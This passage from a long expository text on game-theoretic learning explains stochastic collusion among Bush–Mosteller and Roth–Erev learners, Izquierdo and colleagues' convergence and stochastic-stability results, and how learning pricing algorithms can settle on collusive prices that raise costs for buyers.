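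Fixation can help even slow learners reach stable cooperation. With l = 0.05 and an aspiration level of 2.95, it raised the lock-in rate from 0 to near certainty within 1,000 rounds. At a low learning rate, more failures must accumulate before the steps become large, as the right-hand column of the table suggests, but high aspirations make failures frequent. The finding that slow learners stay trapped therefore holds for learners whose speed never changes. If speed responds to success and failure, the aspiration level can matter more than a player's initial speed.

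### Why fixation makes cooperation last

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with l = 0.5 and an aspiration level of 2, one mismatch halves each Bush–Mosteller player's probability of cooperating, however long the two have cooperated. Under fixation, by contrast, a long record of success is harder to overturn.

In the comparison below, two players each start with an even chance of cooperating and a total propensity of 1. They cooperate for some number of rounds, and then one defects once.

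| Rounds of mutual cooperation | f = 0, before the defection | f = 0, after it | f = 0.5, before the defection | f = 0.5, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

One defection after 50 good rounds reduces the pair's probability of cooperating by about a tenth with fixation and by half without it. With fixation, the victim reacts less to being exploited and the exploiter reacts less to the tempting payoff of 4, so neither is likely to start defecting regularly.

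Fixation reduces the damage from a defection but makes one more likely, because it slows the final approach to certainty, as the figures after ten rounds show. At f = 0.5, a pair still has some chance of never defecting again. In the compact version with f = 1, the remaining chance of a defection falls so slowly that one is certain to happen eventually.

### Hidden assumptions in simple models

Both the Bush–Mosteller and Roth–Erev rules can produce stochastic collusion, but Flache and Macy concluded that integrating the two models had uncovered hidden assumptions that limited how far the results of either applied. A researcher who used only one of the rules might conclude that the exact rule hardly matters. For Flache and Macy, one way to find underlying principles was to align models closely enough to make each a special case of the other's generalisation.

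The two sets of simulations lead to contradictory advice. Without fixation, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do best with an aspiration level in the middle of the window between 1 and 3. A level near the top of that window is hopeless without fixation but almost ideal with fixation at 0.5. Two researchers could therefore agree on the game, the payoffs, the aspirations and the law of effect, and still expect opposite outcomes if they made different assumptions about whether success slows learning.

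The basic mechanism is the same in both cases. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and chance can bring them there. The conditions that make this likely are much less general. We also can't determine from the simulations which value of f is realistic, since f = 0.5 is just the midpoint between the two rules.

### Evidence from people

Flache and Macy proposed an experiment with human participants to separate the two rules. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Their simulations suggest that testing aspirations near the edges of the window would be most informative, because the rules' predictions differ most there. If pairs with high aspirations learned to cooperate and pairs with low aspirations did not, the result would favour fixation.

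A more direct test would also compare two people who are equally likely to cooperate, only one of whom has a long record of satisfying results. Both then get the same disappointing payoff. The Bush–Mosteller rule predicts the same reaction from both if their aspirations and learning rates are equal, while the Roth–Erev rule predicts a weaker reaction from the person with the successful past.

Related experiments have measured how gains and losses affect the speed of learning. In a study that Erev and colleagues review, people guessed 500 times which of two events would occur, one of which occurred 70 percent of the time. One group earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, a second earned 2 or lost 2, and a third earned 0 or lost 4. The first group, which could never lose points, guessed the more likely event significantly less often than the other two. Fixation would produce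 this result if people measured their payoffs against zero, because a player who only gains keeps adding to its total.

But the pattern disappeared when Erev and colleagues moved the payoffs further from zero. They assigned 28 students to two groups, one that earned 6 or 2 points per guess and one that lost 2 or 6. If people still compared payoffs with zero, the group that kept losing should have learned much faster. The two groups didn't differ significantly, and both did about as well as the earlier group that earned 4 or 0. Perhaps people adjusted their standard quickly when every payoff was far from it, as one of Erev and colleagues' models assumes.

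Another of their models explained the results without an accumulating total. Its players average past payoffs and can also follow a strategy of avoiding losses. With only two adjustable parameters, it fitted the guessing tasks best, although the model with a quickly adjusting standard predicted behaviour better in twelve other games. So losses can speed up human learning, but these experiments don't show that accumulated success is what slows it down.

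Evidence that people learn by aspirations also doesn't settle whether their learning involves fixation. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) used a Bush–Mosteller model in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* to explain two patterns from experiments on social dilemmas in groups. People often cooperate more when others have just cooperated, and in the "moody" variant this depends on whether they cooperated themselves. A rule without fixation can account for this behaviour, but a rule with some fixation might too.

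More direct evidence for the link between learning speed and cooperation comes from Bereby-Meyer and Roth's *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, which added randomness to the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Psychologists know that such randomness slows learning even when average payoffs stay the same. In the repeated game, it made players much worse at learning to cooperate, although they could see exactly what their partners had done. When players met a new opponent each time, the randomness increased cooperation by slowing its usual decline. These players had information that Bush–Mosteller learners lack, so the experiment doesn't test stochastic collusion. But it shows that slower learning can prevent people from reaching cooperation in a lasting relationship, though it can preserve cooperation among strangers.

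## What the proofs of 2007 showed about the short and the long run

In some of Macy and Flache's simulations, every pair settled on mutual cooperation, a lock-in rate of 1. This puzzled Izquierdo and colleagues and prompted their work on the model, because the Bush–Mosteller equations make complete lock-in impossible. If each player's probability of cooperating starts strictly between 0 and 1, it never reaches 0 or 1, so all four outcomes stay possible in every later round.

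In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the aspiration level is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and then cooperate for 100 rounds in a row, each still has about a one in six trillion chance of defecting in the next round.

### What rounding does to a simulation

The way computers store numbers may be part of the explanation. Most simulations use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Izquierdo and Polhill (2006), in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, tested how this rounding affects the pair above. They programmed the model twice, once in ordinary double precision (53 binary digits) and once in exact fractions, and ran each version 1,000 times for 2,000 rounds.

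The two versions produced exactly the same two million decisions for each player. But in every floating-point run, the probability of cooperating, p, reached 1 − 2^(−52) and stayed there. Just below 1, the numbers that double precision can store are 2^(−53) apart. Another match should raise p by a quarter of its distance to 1, or 2^(−54). The exact result is midway between two storable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to the old value. A pair starting at 0.5 gets stuck after about 120 straight matches.

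In exact arithmetic, the pair never returns to an earlier state. The value of p starts at 1/2, which is an odd number divided by a power of two. A mismatch doubles the denominator, a match multiplies it by four, and the numerator stays odd in both cases. The denominator in lowest terms therefore grows every round, so no value of p can occur twice.

The exact version also produced cooperation, so rounding doesn't create it but only makes it look final. We should therefore read a lock-in rate as the share of pairs so close to certain cooperation that another defection is very unlikely. Izquierdo and Polhill concluded that floating-point simulation gives reliable statistics for this model but can't establish by itself what happens in the very long run.

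### Stricter definitions

In *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007) used proofs to study the long run. They first needed exact definitions, because Macy and Flache had used "self-reinforcing equilibrium" variously for a state of the players, an outcome that satisfies both players, and an endless series of such outcomes.

In the stricter version, a self-reinforcing equilibrium is an absorbing state (one that the players never leave once they are in it) in which both receive a positive stimulus. The second condition excludes a pair whose payoffs exactly equal their aspirations. Such a pair would also stay where it was, but the outcome wouldn't draw in players who were merely close to it.

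The new definition of a self-correcting equilibrium uses a differential equation, which describes smooth change. Real learners jump after every round. We can replace the jumps with a smooth flow that has, at each point, the direction and speed of the expected motion:

dp/dt = expected motion at p

Here p stands for both players' probabilities of cooperating. A self-correcting equilibrium is an asymptotically stable point of this equation, which means any path starting close enough to the point stays close and converges to it.

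Macy and Flache had asked only that the expected change be zero and that reward and punishment both be possible. A Stag Hunt with an aspiration level of 0.5 shows why this isn't enough. The payoffs for R, T, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the largest distance from the aspiration level is 3.5, so the stimuli are 1, 5/7, 1/7 and −1/7. Let p be one player's probability of cooperating and q the other's. Weighting the four possible changes in p by their probabilities gives:

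expected change in p = l × p × [2q(1 − p) − (1 − q)] ÷ 7

This is zero when p and q are both 0.5. A lone cooperator is punished there and every other payoff is a reward, so the point meets both of the older conditions. But if the players are equally likely to cooperate, the formula becomes:

expected change in p = l × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ÷ 7

The last bracket is positive above 0.5 and negative below it. If both players move to 0.6, they tend to keep rising, and if both move to 0.4, they tend to keep falling. But if one player is at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, the first falls on average and the second rises, so the difference between them tends to shrink.

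Mathematicians call this a saddle point because it resembles a mountain pass, where a ball pushed toward either peak rolls back, but one pushed toward either valley keeps going. The stricter definition excludes saddle points. The balance point at 0.366 in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets the stricter definition, since Izquierdo shows that every path of the differential equation ends there except the one that starts where cooperation is certain.

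Under the newer definitions, a state can be both self-reinforcing and self-correcting, which the older definitions ruled out. In this Stag Hunt, that is true of the state where both players are certain to cooperate and the state where both are certain to defect. Each state satisfies both players, and the average motion nearby leads toward it.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem covers any game with two players and two moves each. Each player's aspiration must be fixed and must differ from every payoff that player could receive. The aspirations must also be either both below or both above the players' maximins, the highest payoffs they can guarantee themselves.

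If both players' aspirations are below the maximin, at least one self-reinforcing equilibrium exists, and the players converge to such an equilibrium with probability 1. Players who start with some chance of making either move could end up at any of these equilibria, and their starting point affects how likely each one is.

If both aspirations are above the maximin and a self-reinforcing equilibrium exists, the pair again converges to one with probability 1. If none exists, the process is ergodic, meaning that the long-run chance of finding the players' probabilities in any given range doesn't depend on where they started. An example is a Prisoner's Dilemma pair with aspirations of 3.5, which never settles.

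In the three social dilemmas, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that can satisfy both players when their aspirations are above the maximin. If their aspirations are also below R, they therefore converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1. This holds for every starting point, every learning rate between 0 and 1, and any size of temptation.

A pair can lock into cooperation even though another defection always remains possible. Each defection moves the probabilities by a substantial amount, so a pair that converges to cooperation can defect only a finite number of times. However, an observer could never be sure that a particular defection was the last.

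The condition that both aspirations lie on the same side of the maximin matters. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an aspiration level of 0.5 and the other has a level of 2. Mutual cooperation would satisfy both, but the first player is also satisfied whenever it defects, since it gets 4 or 1. There is therefore a positive chance that it will defect forever. The second player then gets 0 or 1, is always disappointed, and keeps switching, so the pair may never converge.

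The theorem extends to a finite group whose members meet in random pairs. If everyone's aspiration lies between the maximin and R, the whole group ends up cooperating with probability 1. Vega-Redondo and Palomino found less cooperation, but their population was very large and its shared aspiration level moved with experience.

### The idea of the proof

The proof relies on a theory of "distance-diminishing" learning models that the psychologist M. Frank Norman published in 1968. If two copies of the same pair of players start with different probabilities, they become more alike each time the same outcome occurs in both. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, a match shrinks the difference between the copies by a quarter and a mismatch shrinks it by half. The players' starting point therefore matters less and less compared with the series of outcomes.

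Izquierdo then uses three more facts. First, an outcome that can happen once can happen any number of times in a row, and a long enough run brings the players as close as we like to one particular state. Second, if the outcome satisfies both players, that state is absorbing. Third, from any starting point, an outcome that satisfies both players can occur within three rounds.

The third fact is the least obvious, because a player might start out certain to defect. Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is certain to cooperate and the other is certain to defect. In the first round, the cooperator gets 0 and is no longer certain to cooperate, while the defector gets 4 and remains certain to defect. In the second round, the first player may defect too, which gives both players 1. The second player is disappointed and no longer certain to defect, so both may cooperate in the third round.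 Aspirations above the maximin guarantee this kind of escape, because whatever a player does, the other can disappoint it.

For a pair with equal probabilities, we can also check directly that mismatches eventually stop. With l = 0.5, the chance that an endless run of matches starts in the next round is lowest, at about 1.3 percent, when p is a little above 0.1. After every mismatch, the pair therefore has at least this chance of never mismatching again. The chance of 500 or more mismatches is well below 1 percent, and the chance of infinitely many is zero.

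### Why the average motion points the other way

The theorem is consistent with the expected motion, which leads away from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because rare large falls outweigh frequent small gains. The expected motion is an average, and it is a poor guide to what most pairs do. Of 1,000 pairs in which both players have p = 0.999, about two mismatch in the next round and pull the average down, but about 992 will never mismatch again.

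The pairs that fall get further chances, and those that succeed have almost no downward drift. At p = 0.999, the average fall is less than 0.001 a round, and it shrinks further as p rises. The expected motion is downward everywhere between 0.366 and 1, so any increase in the average across all pairs must come from pairs below 0.366. These pairs tend to rise, some go past 0.366, and a few of those begin a run that never ends.

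Nash equilibrium, which the learners know nothing about, helps determine which way the average motion goes. Suppose the other player is certain to cooperate. A player who cooperates with probability p then has this expected change:

expected change in p = l × p(1 − p) × (stimulus from R − stimulus from T)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is larger than R, so the change is negative. Defections are rare near full cooperation, but each one brings a bigger reward than cooperation does. The 2007 paper proves more generally that a self-reinforcing equilibrium is unstable under the average motion if it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

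A Nash equilibrium isn't necessarily stable, though. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt is a Nash equilibrium because a player who deviates from it earns less. With an aspiration level of 2, the average motion still leads away from mutual cooperation, because one player's defection gives the other the strongest possible punishment. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the other player is only mildly disappointed, and the average motion leads back. Outcomes tend to be most stable when a deviation hurts the player who deviates but not the other player. Izquierdo connects this to similar findings for other kinds of learners.

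### The chance of an unbroken run

How likely is it that two players will cooperate from now on without a single defection? Suppose both have p = 0.9 and l = 0.5. Each starts 0.1 away from certainty, and every round of mutual cooperation removes a quarter of that distance. After t such rounds, each player cooperates with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.75^t. The chance that both always cooperate is the product of these probabilities over all future rounds, squared because there are two players:

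[(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.75) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.75²) × …]²

| Round | Each player's chance of cooperating | Chance that both cooperate | Chance of no defection so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.617 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.938 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.459 |

The last column keeps falling, but by less each round. After the tenth round, each player's remaining chances of defecting add up to 0.1 × 0.75^10 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.023. Together, the two players' chances can lower the tenth-round figure by no more than about 4.5 percent of its value. The answer must therefore lie between 43.8 and 45.9 percent. A longer calculation gives 43.9 percent, which matches the "approximately 44%" that Izquierdo and colleagues report. They credit the economist Jörgen Weibull with help on the calculation, and trace the proof of the bound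 behind it to Bush and Mosteller's 1955 book.

If two players cooperate without a break, each one's chances of defecting add up to (1 − p) ÷ (l × s) over all future rounds, where s is the stimulus from mutual cooperation. In this example the sum is 0.4 for each player and 0.8 for both, so the chance that neither ever defects is roughly e^(−0.8), or 0.45. Halving the learning rate doubles the sum, because each player's chance of defecting then falls half as fast.

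### Medium, long and ultralong run

The theorem establishes where the players end up but not how long they take to get there. Izquierdo and colleagues describe the process in terms borrowed from the economists Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan. The medium run is the period in which the players are still adjusting toward a first equilibrium. The long run is the time they need to reach the neighbourhood of that equilibrium, where they then linger. The ultralong run is a period long enough for the limiting behaviour to describe the players well.

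Fast learners hardly have separate periods, since they reach their final behaviour quickly. For slow learners, the periods are easy to tell apart.

In the medium run, slow learners closely follow the path of the differential equation. The learning rate l affects only how fast they move along it, so learners who start at the same point are at about the same place when the number of rounds multiplied by l is the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the path from p = 0.5 reaches about 0.38 when this product is 2, which takes 32 rounds at l = 1/16 and 2,000 rounds at l = 0.001.

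The 2007 paper proves that as l falls toward zero, the chance of straying more than any fixed distance from the path also falls to zero, provided the number of rounds times l stays bounded. This confirmed a 1997 conjecture by the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin. The spread around the path is proportional to the square root of l, so players who learn at a quarter of the speed scatter half as widely.

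The path ends at the self-correcting equilibrium, and slow learners then stay near it. At l = 1/16, the standard deviation around 0.366 is about 0.06, so a probability of 0.9 is about nine standard deviations away. The normal curve isn't accurate that far out, but the distance suggests that escapes are very rare.

The learners are nevertheless certain to escape, and in the ultralong run that follows, the differential equation is badly misleading. From any starting point short of certain cooperation, its path settles at 0.366, while the actual learners end up cooperating. The two can differ because Bush–Mosteller players never reduce the size of their steps. In models where steps shrink at a suitable rate, as in the basic Roth–Erev rule, average and actual motion generally converge in the long run.

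The next table shows how much later the ultralong run begins as learning slows. The second column gives the chance of unbroken cooperation starting from p = 0.9. The third uses the standard approximation from probability theory for rare escapes, under which the average wait at the self-correcting equilibrium grows roughly in proportion to e^(1.8 ÷ l). Other factors also affect the wait but change much more slowly, so the column indicates how fast the wait grows but does not give the number of rounds.

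| Learning rate | Chance of unbroken cooperation from 0.9 | e^(1.8 ÷ l) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 44% | 37 |
| 1/4 | 19% | 1,300 |
| 1/8 | 3.7% | 1.8 million |
| 1/16 | 0.14% | 3 trillion |

Halving the learning rate squares the number in the last column. This explains why nearly all the simulated pairs with l = 1/2 were cooperating after 512 rounds, while those with l = 1/16 were still near 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds, a tiny fraction of the wait for cooperation at that rate.

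### Forecasts from limits and from simulations

In the simulation, two learners with l = 1/16 had a cooperation rate of about 37 percent, with no sign of change over 2,097,152 rounds. At one round a day, that is more than 5,700 years, and for all of that time 37 percent would be a much better forecast than the cooperation one might predict from the theorem alone. But the learners do not stay at 37 percent forever, even though the simulation alone would look like strong evidence that they do.

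The same caution applies to the zeros in Macy and Flache's results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2.95, no pair locked in within 250 rounds. The theorem covers this case too, since 2.95 lies between the maximin and R, but it guarantees cooperation only in the limit, so the two results don't conflict.

To make a forecast, we need to compare the number of rounds the players will play with the number they need to escape. Running a simulation for longer is a poor way to find the second number, because a pair that will escape after a trillion rounds looks the same after a thousand rounds as after a million. Varying the learning rate is more informative. If pairs escape quickly at 1/2, more slowly at 1/4 and hardly ever at 1/8, the trend suggests that the apparent resting point at 1/16 is temporary.

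Izquierdo thinks the earlier periods usually matter more than the limit in real social settings. Social systems adapt and reorganise themselves, so the game is likely to change before its players reach the ultralong run.

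## Why small mistakes can undo cooperation

The 2007 convergence theorem assumes that players always make the move they have chosen. In their 2008 paper, Izquierdo and colleagues dropped this assumption and gave the players "trembling hands", an idea from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A player chooses a move as before, but with a small probability ε it makes the other move instead. It then learns from the move it actually made.

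The learning rule now changes a player's propensity to cooperate, p, which is the probability that it intends to cooperate. The probability that it really does so is:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If ε is 0.001, a player with p = 1 still defects by mistake once in 1,000 rounds on average. In a pair of such players, one of them defects by mistake about once in 500 rounds.

With these mistakes, cooperation with probability 1 is no longer an absorbing state. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5, one mistaken defection halves both players' propensities to cooperate from 1 to 0.5, as any other mismatch would.

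An absorbing state can survive mistakes only if each player has one move that always satisfies it and another that never does. This can't happen in a social dilemma. For cooperation always to satisfy and defection never to, the aspiration level would have to be below S and above T, but T is larger than S. For the reverse, it would have to be below P and above R, but R is larger than P. The pair therefore never settles permanently in any of the three dilemmas. Norman's theory also implies that the process becomes ergodic, so its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where the pair started.

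### Recovery at two learning speeds

Izquierdo and colleagues show sample runs of this Prisoner's Dilemma with an error rate of 0.001 and two learning rates. At l = 0.5, the pair soon reaches cooperation, loses it when someone defects, and quickly recovers it. At l = 0.25, the pair spends longer around the self-correcting equilibrium and usually needs many rounds after a defection to cooperate again.

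Slower learners find it harder to recover from a mistake, even though they lose less from it. Their propensities fall from 1 to 0.75, while those of the faster learners fall to 0.5. But the slower learners also gain less from each match, so they need a longer run of lucky matches to recover. If no further mistakes occur, the chance of an endless run of matches starting right after the fall is about 3 percent for the fast pair and 2 percent for the slow one. Most pairs fail at this first attempt and drift toward the self-correcting equilibrium at 0.37. From there, the chance of starting an endless run is just under 2 percent for the fast pair and about 1 in 4,000 for the slow one.

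Whether an error rate counts as small therefore depends on how quickly the players recover. Nearly all fast pairs settle on cooperation within 512 rounds if nobody makes a mistake, so they still cooperate most of the time when a mistake happens every 500 rounds or so. The earlier approximation for rare escapes, e^(1.8 ÷ l), suggests that the slow pair takes about 35 times as long to settle on cooperation, so the next mistake will often come before it has recovered.

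More frequent mistakes damage cooperation even among fast learners. At an error rate of 0.1, two players who both intend to cooperate mismatch in 18 percent of rounds and have a 14 percent chance of matching ten times in a row. In the simulations, average cooperation fell as the error rate rose.

### Stochastic stability

Any error rate above zero removes the absorbing states, so we need another way to decide which equilibria last. In *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning*, Greenwald (2012) credits Dean Foster and Peyton Young with arguing in 1990 that learning models should allow for mistakes because players are prone to make them. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays above zero as the error rate falls toward zero.

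With an aspiration level of 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one self-reinforcing equilibrium, mutual cooperation. When mistakes are rarer, the two learners cooperate for longer between interruptions but take about as long to recover from each one. The share of time they spend near cooperation therefore approaches 100 percent as the error rate approaches zero.

Stochastic stability matters more when there are several self-reinforcing equilibria. One example is the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level and a learning rate of 0.5. About 70 percent of pairs starting at 0.9 ended in cooperation and 30 percent in defection. When Izquierdo and colleagues added mistakes and ran 10,000 simulations at each of several error rates, cooperation declined over time. The results clearly suggest that only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

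The difference comes from what a mistake does near each equilibrium. At this aspiration level, the stimuli for T, R, P and S are 1, 5/7, 1/7 and −1/7. The table shows how the players' propensities to cooperate change after each possible mistake.

| Propensities before | Mistake | Payoffs | Propensities after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | First player defects | 4 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.93 |
| 1 and 1 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 0.93 and 0.93 |
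| 0 and 0 | First player cooperates | 0 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 and 0 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.36 and 0.36 |

One mistaken defection can end a cooperative relationship. The payoff of 4 reinforces defection, so the player who defected is now as likely to defect as to cooperate. Its partner is only slightly discouraged from cooperating and keeps giving it chances to earn 4 again. The runs without mistakes provide an estimate of how often pairs recover from a defection. Two players who each start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating have a 56 percent chance of never defecting. Since about 70 percent of pairs ended in cooperation, only about a third of the pairs with at least one defection recovered.

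One mistaken act of cooperation has no such effect on a pair that always defects. The cooperator gets 0, which discourages it from cooperating, and the defector gets 4, which encourages it to keep defecting. If each had a propensity to cooperate of 0.1 instead of 0, the mistake would lower the cooperator's to 0.093 and the defector's to 0.05, moving the pair closer to full defection.

Both players have to cooperate in the same round to leave full defection. At an error rate of 0.001, this happens by mistake about once in a million rounds. A single mistake is enough to disrupt full cooperation, and that happens about once in 500 rounds. Even after both players cooperate by mistake, they have less than a 1 percent chance of cooperating without a break from then on.

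Rarer mistakes make the imbalance worse. Dividing the error rate by ten makes single mistakes ten times rarer but double mistakes a hundred times rarer. The pair then stays in cooperation about ten times longer but in defection about a hundred times longer, so the share of time it spends cooperating tends to zero as the error rate falls. This argument explains the simulation results, though it isn't a full proof.

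The limit can still be a poor guide to how a particular pair will behave. If each player makes a mistake once in a million rounds on average, a pair that has settled on cooperation will keep it for about 500,000 rounds on average before the first mistake. Over any shorter period, the pair's behavior depends heavily on whether it first settled on cooperation or defection.

### How a deviation affects the other player

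In the thesis that developed these results, Izquierdo argues that the stability of an outcome depends both on whether a player would gain by deviating, as in a Nash equilibrium, and on how the deviation affects the other players. If it hurts them, they may change their own behaviour, and the original outcome then breaks down even if the deviator wants to return to it.

Izquierdo calls an outcome "protected", a term from Bendor and colleagues, if no player's deviation hurts anyone else. An outcome is a strict Nash equilibrium if every deviation makes the deviator worse off. As the average motion suggested, outcomes with both properties tend to be the most stable, but for Bush–Mosteller players an outcome must also satisfy everyone.

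| Outcome | Deviator's payoff | Other player's payoff | Strict Nash? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation | 3 → 4 | 3 → 0 | no | no |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection | 1 → 0 | 1 → 4 | yes | yes |
| Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation | 4 → 3 | 4 → 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt, mutual defection | 1 → 0 | 1 → 3 | yes | yes |

Chicken has no protected equilibrium. When one player defects and the other cooperates, if the cooperator then defects by mistake, both get 0, so the mistake hurts the original defector too.

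The principle also holds for the case-based players Izquierdo studied, which learn quite differently. They remember what each move earned the last time they tried it in a similar situation, and choose the move that earned more. Suppose two of them are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each remembers earning 3 from cooperation and 1 from defection. If one defects by mistake, it earns 4 and defects again. Its partner, having earned 0 from cooperating, now defects too, and both earn 1. The first player still remembers earning 3 from cooperation, so it tries that again and gets 0. Both now remember earning 0 from cooperation and at least 1 from defection, so they defect until another mistake occurs.

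Without mistakes, these players usually end up in cycles that include mutual cooperation. When they make mistakes and perceive situations in the same way, they both cooperate in the long run only about 5 percent of the time at an error rate of 0.1, 0.5 percent at 0.01 and 0.05 percent at 0.001. More generally, if a game with two players and two moves has a protected strict Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium is the only stochastically stable outcome for these learners.

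### How much of the Nash prediction returns

When aspirations are low, mistakes bring back the classical prediction for the Prisoner's Dilemma. At an aspiration level of 0.5, the pair defects nearly all the time in the long run, as two rational players would in the one-shot game. The learners keep defecting because a player who cooperates by accident gets nothing, while the other, who defected, is pleased with the result. They never work out that defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

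At an aspiration level of 2, the prediction still doesn't hold. Mutual defection is still a protected strict Nash equilibrium, but it pays both players less than they aspire to, so they keep moving away from it. If mistakes are rare enough, the players spend most of their time cooperating, even though mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

In the Stag Hunt, we can't predict from Nash equilibrium alone whether to expect mutual cooperation or mutual defection. At an aspiration level of 0.5, a single mistake can start a slide from cooperation to defection, but only a double mistake can start a move the other way. This difference favours mutual defection, where each player gets 1, over mutual cooperation, where each gets 4. In Chicken, single mistakes can lead in both directions between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection, so the same argument doesn't settle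 which lasts. For the case-based players, Izquierdo found that a stochastically stable outcome in Chicken need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### Later results on stable states

Izquierdo and colleagues left a general description of the stochastically stable states to future work. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, gave one for a close relative of the Bush–Mosteller rule. In this version, every payoff is positive and reinforces the move that earned it, as if the players' aspirations were below all their payoffs. As mistakes become rare, such learners spend nearly all their time in states where each player is practically certain to choose one particular move. Chasparis also showed that we can find the stable states by letting one player make one mistake, working out where the players settle if no one makes another, and repeating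 this from each state.

Aspirations can change which equilibrium is stable. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) simulates a coordination game in which one equilibrium pays both players more and another is safer for a player unsure what the other will do. Under the original learning rule, the safer equilibrium was the stable one. When moves that fell short of a player's aspiration received less reinforcement, the higher-paying equilibrium became stable instead.

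*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) extends the analysis to games in which players can get from any outcome to a Nash equilibrium through a series of changes that each benefit the player making them. If the learning steps and the noise in the payoffs are small enough, the stable states are Nash equilibria in which nobody randomizes. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to this class once we add a constant to make all its payoffs positive, so its stable state is mutual defection.

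This fits the result for Bush–Mosteller players with an aspiration level of 0.5 but doesn't apply to those with a level of 2. In Chasparis's model, even a disappointing payoff makes a move more likely, though by less than a satisfying one. Two players who keep defecting therefore become more and more likely to defect, whereas stochastic collusion relies on disappointment making defection less likely.

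The kind of mistake also matters. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, small random shocks to aspirations can unsettle two players who have grown used to mutual defection, whereas a single mistaken move like the one described above leaves them where they were.

Mistakes can even favour good outcomes if satisfied players make fewer of them. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, studied players who form beliefs about each other's strategies, test those beliefs against what they observe, and respond to them almost optimally. Even a player whose belief passes the test replaces it at random with probability ξ^v, where ξ is between 0 and 1 and v rises with the payoff the player expects. If ξ is 0.01, a player with v = 1 does this 1 percent of the time and a player with v = 2 only 0.01 percent of the time.

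The worst-off player is therefore the most likely to upset an outcome. As ξ falls toward zero, and under further conditions on the learning process, the stable states are approximate Nash equilibria of the repeated game that make the lowest v as high as possible. If all players turn payoffs into v by the same rule, these equilibria make the worst-off player as well off as possible. With trembling hands, by contrast, a player earning 3 from mutual cooperation is just as likely to slip as one earning 1 from mutual defection.

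## From firms with profit targets to pricing algorithms, 2000 to 2020

Sellers in the same market can also learn to cooperate, and their buyers then pay higher prices. When a market has only a few sellers, all of them earn more if they all keep their prices high (mutual cooperation), but each can gain by undercutting the rest (defection).

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduce such a market to two sellers and two prices. A unit costs each seller 1. The low price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium price when sellers can charge any price. The high price, 1.93, is what a monopolist who owned both firms would charge.

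| Own price | Rival's price | Profit | Payoff in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.338 | R |
| High | Low | 0.118 | S |
| Low | High | 0.368 | T |
| Low | Low | 0.223 | P |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both sellers charge the high price, each earns 51 percent more than if both charge the low one. But this cooperation harms the buyers, who are not players in the game. The demand formula behind these profits implies that they pay 31 percent more per unit and buy 23 percent less.

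Two Bush–Mosteller learners could both come to charge the high price without understanding the market. If their profit aspirations were between 0.223 and 0.338, the only outcome that satisfied both would be for both to charge the high price. By the 2007 convergence theorem, they would eventually settle on that outcome if neither made mistakes.

### Firms that keep up with the average

Real firms can't choose their aspirations freely, because a company that keeps earning less than others risks bankruptcy, a takeover or new managers. Huw Dixon's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2000) builds this pressure into a model of an economy with many identical markets, each with two firms. In the long run, every firm must aspire to at least the economy-wide average profit. A firm repeats its last move if it meets its aspiration and otherwise experiments, trying each available move with at least some minimum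 probability.

Dixon proved that if any markets collude at some point, the share of colluding markets approaches 100 percent. Colluding here means maximizing the two firms' joint profit, which Dixon assumes they can do while earning equal profits. Colluding firms therefore always earn at least the economy's average profit, and they never change their behavior. In any market where a firm earns less than the average, that firm experiments, and the pair eventually reaches the collusive moves and stays there. The only other markets that could last are those where both firms earn at least the average without colluding. But if every firm in the economy earns at least the average, they must all earn exactly the average. Since some of them are colluding, that average is the collusive profit, which two firms cannot both earn without colluding.

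One of Dixon's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma, here with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Suppose that all firms start with a random move, aim for exactly the current average payoff, and toss a coin to choose between the two moves whenever they fall short.

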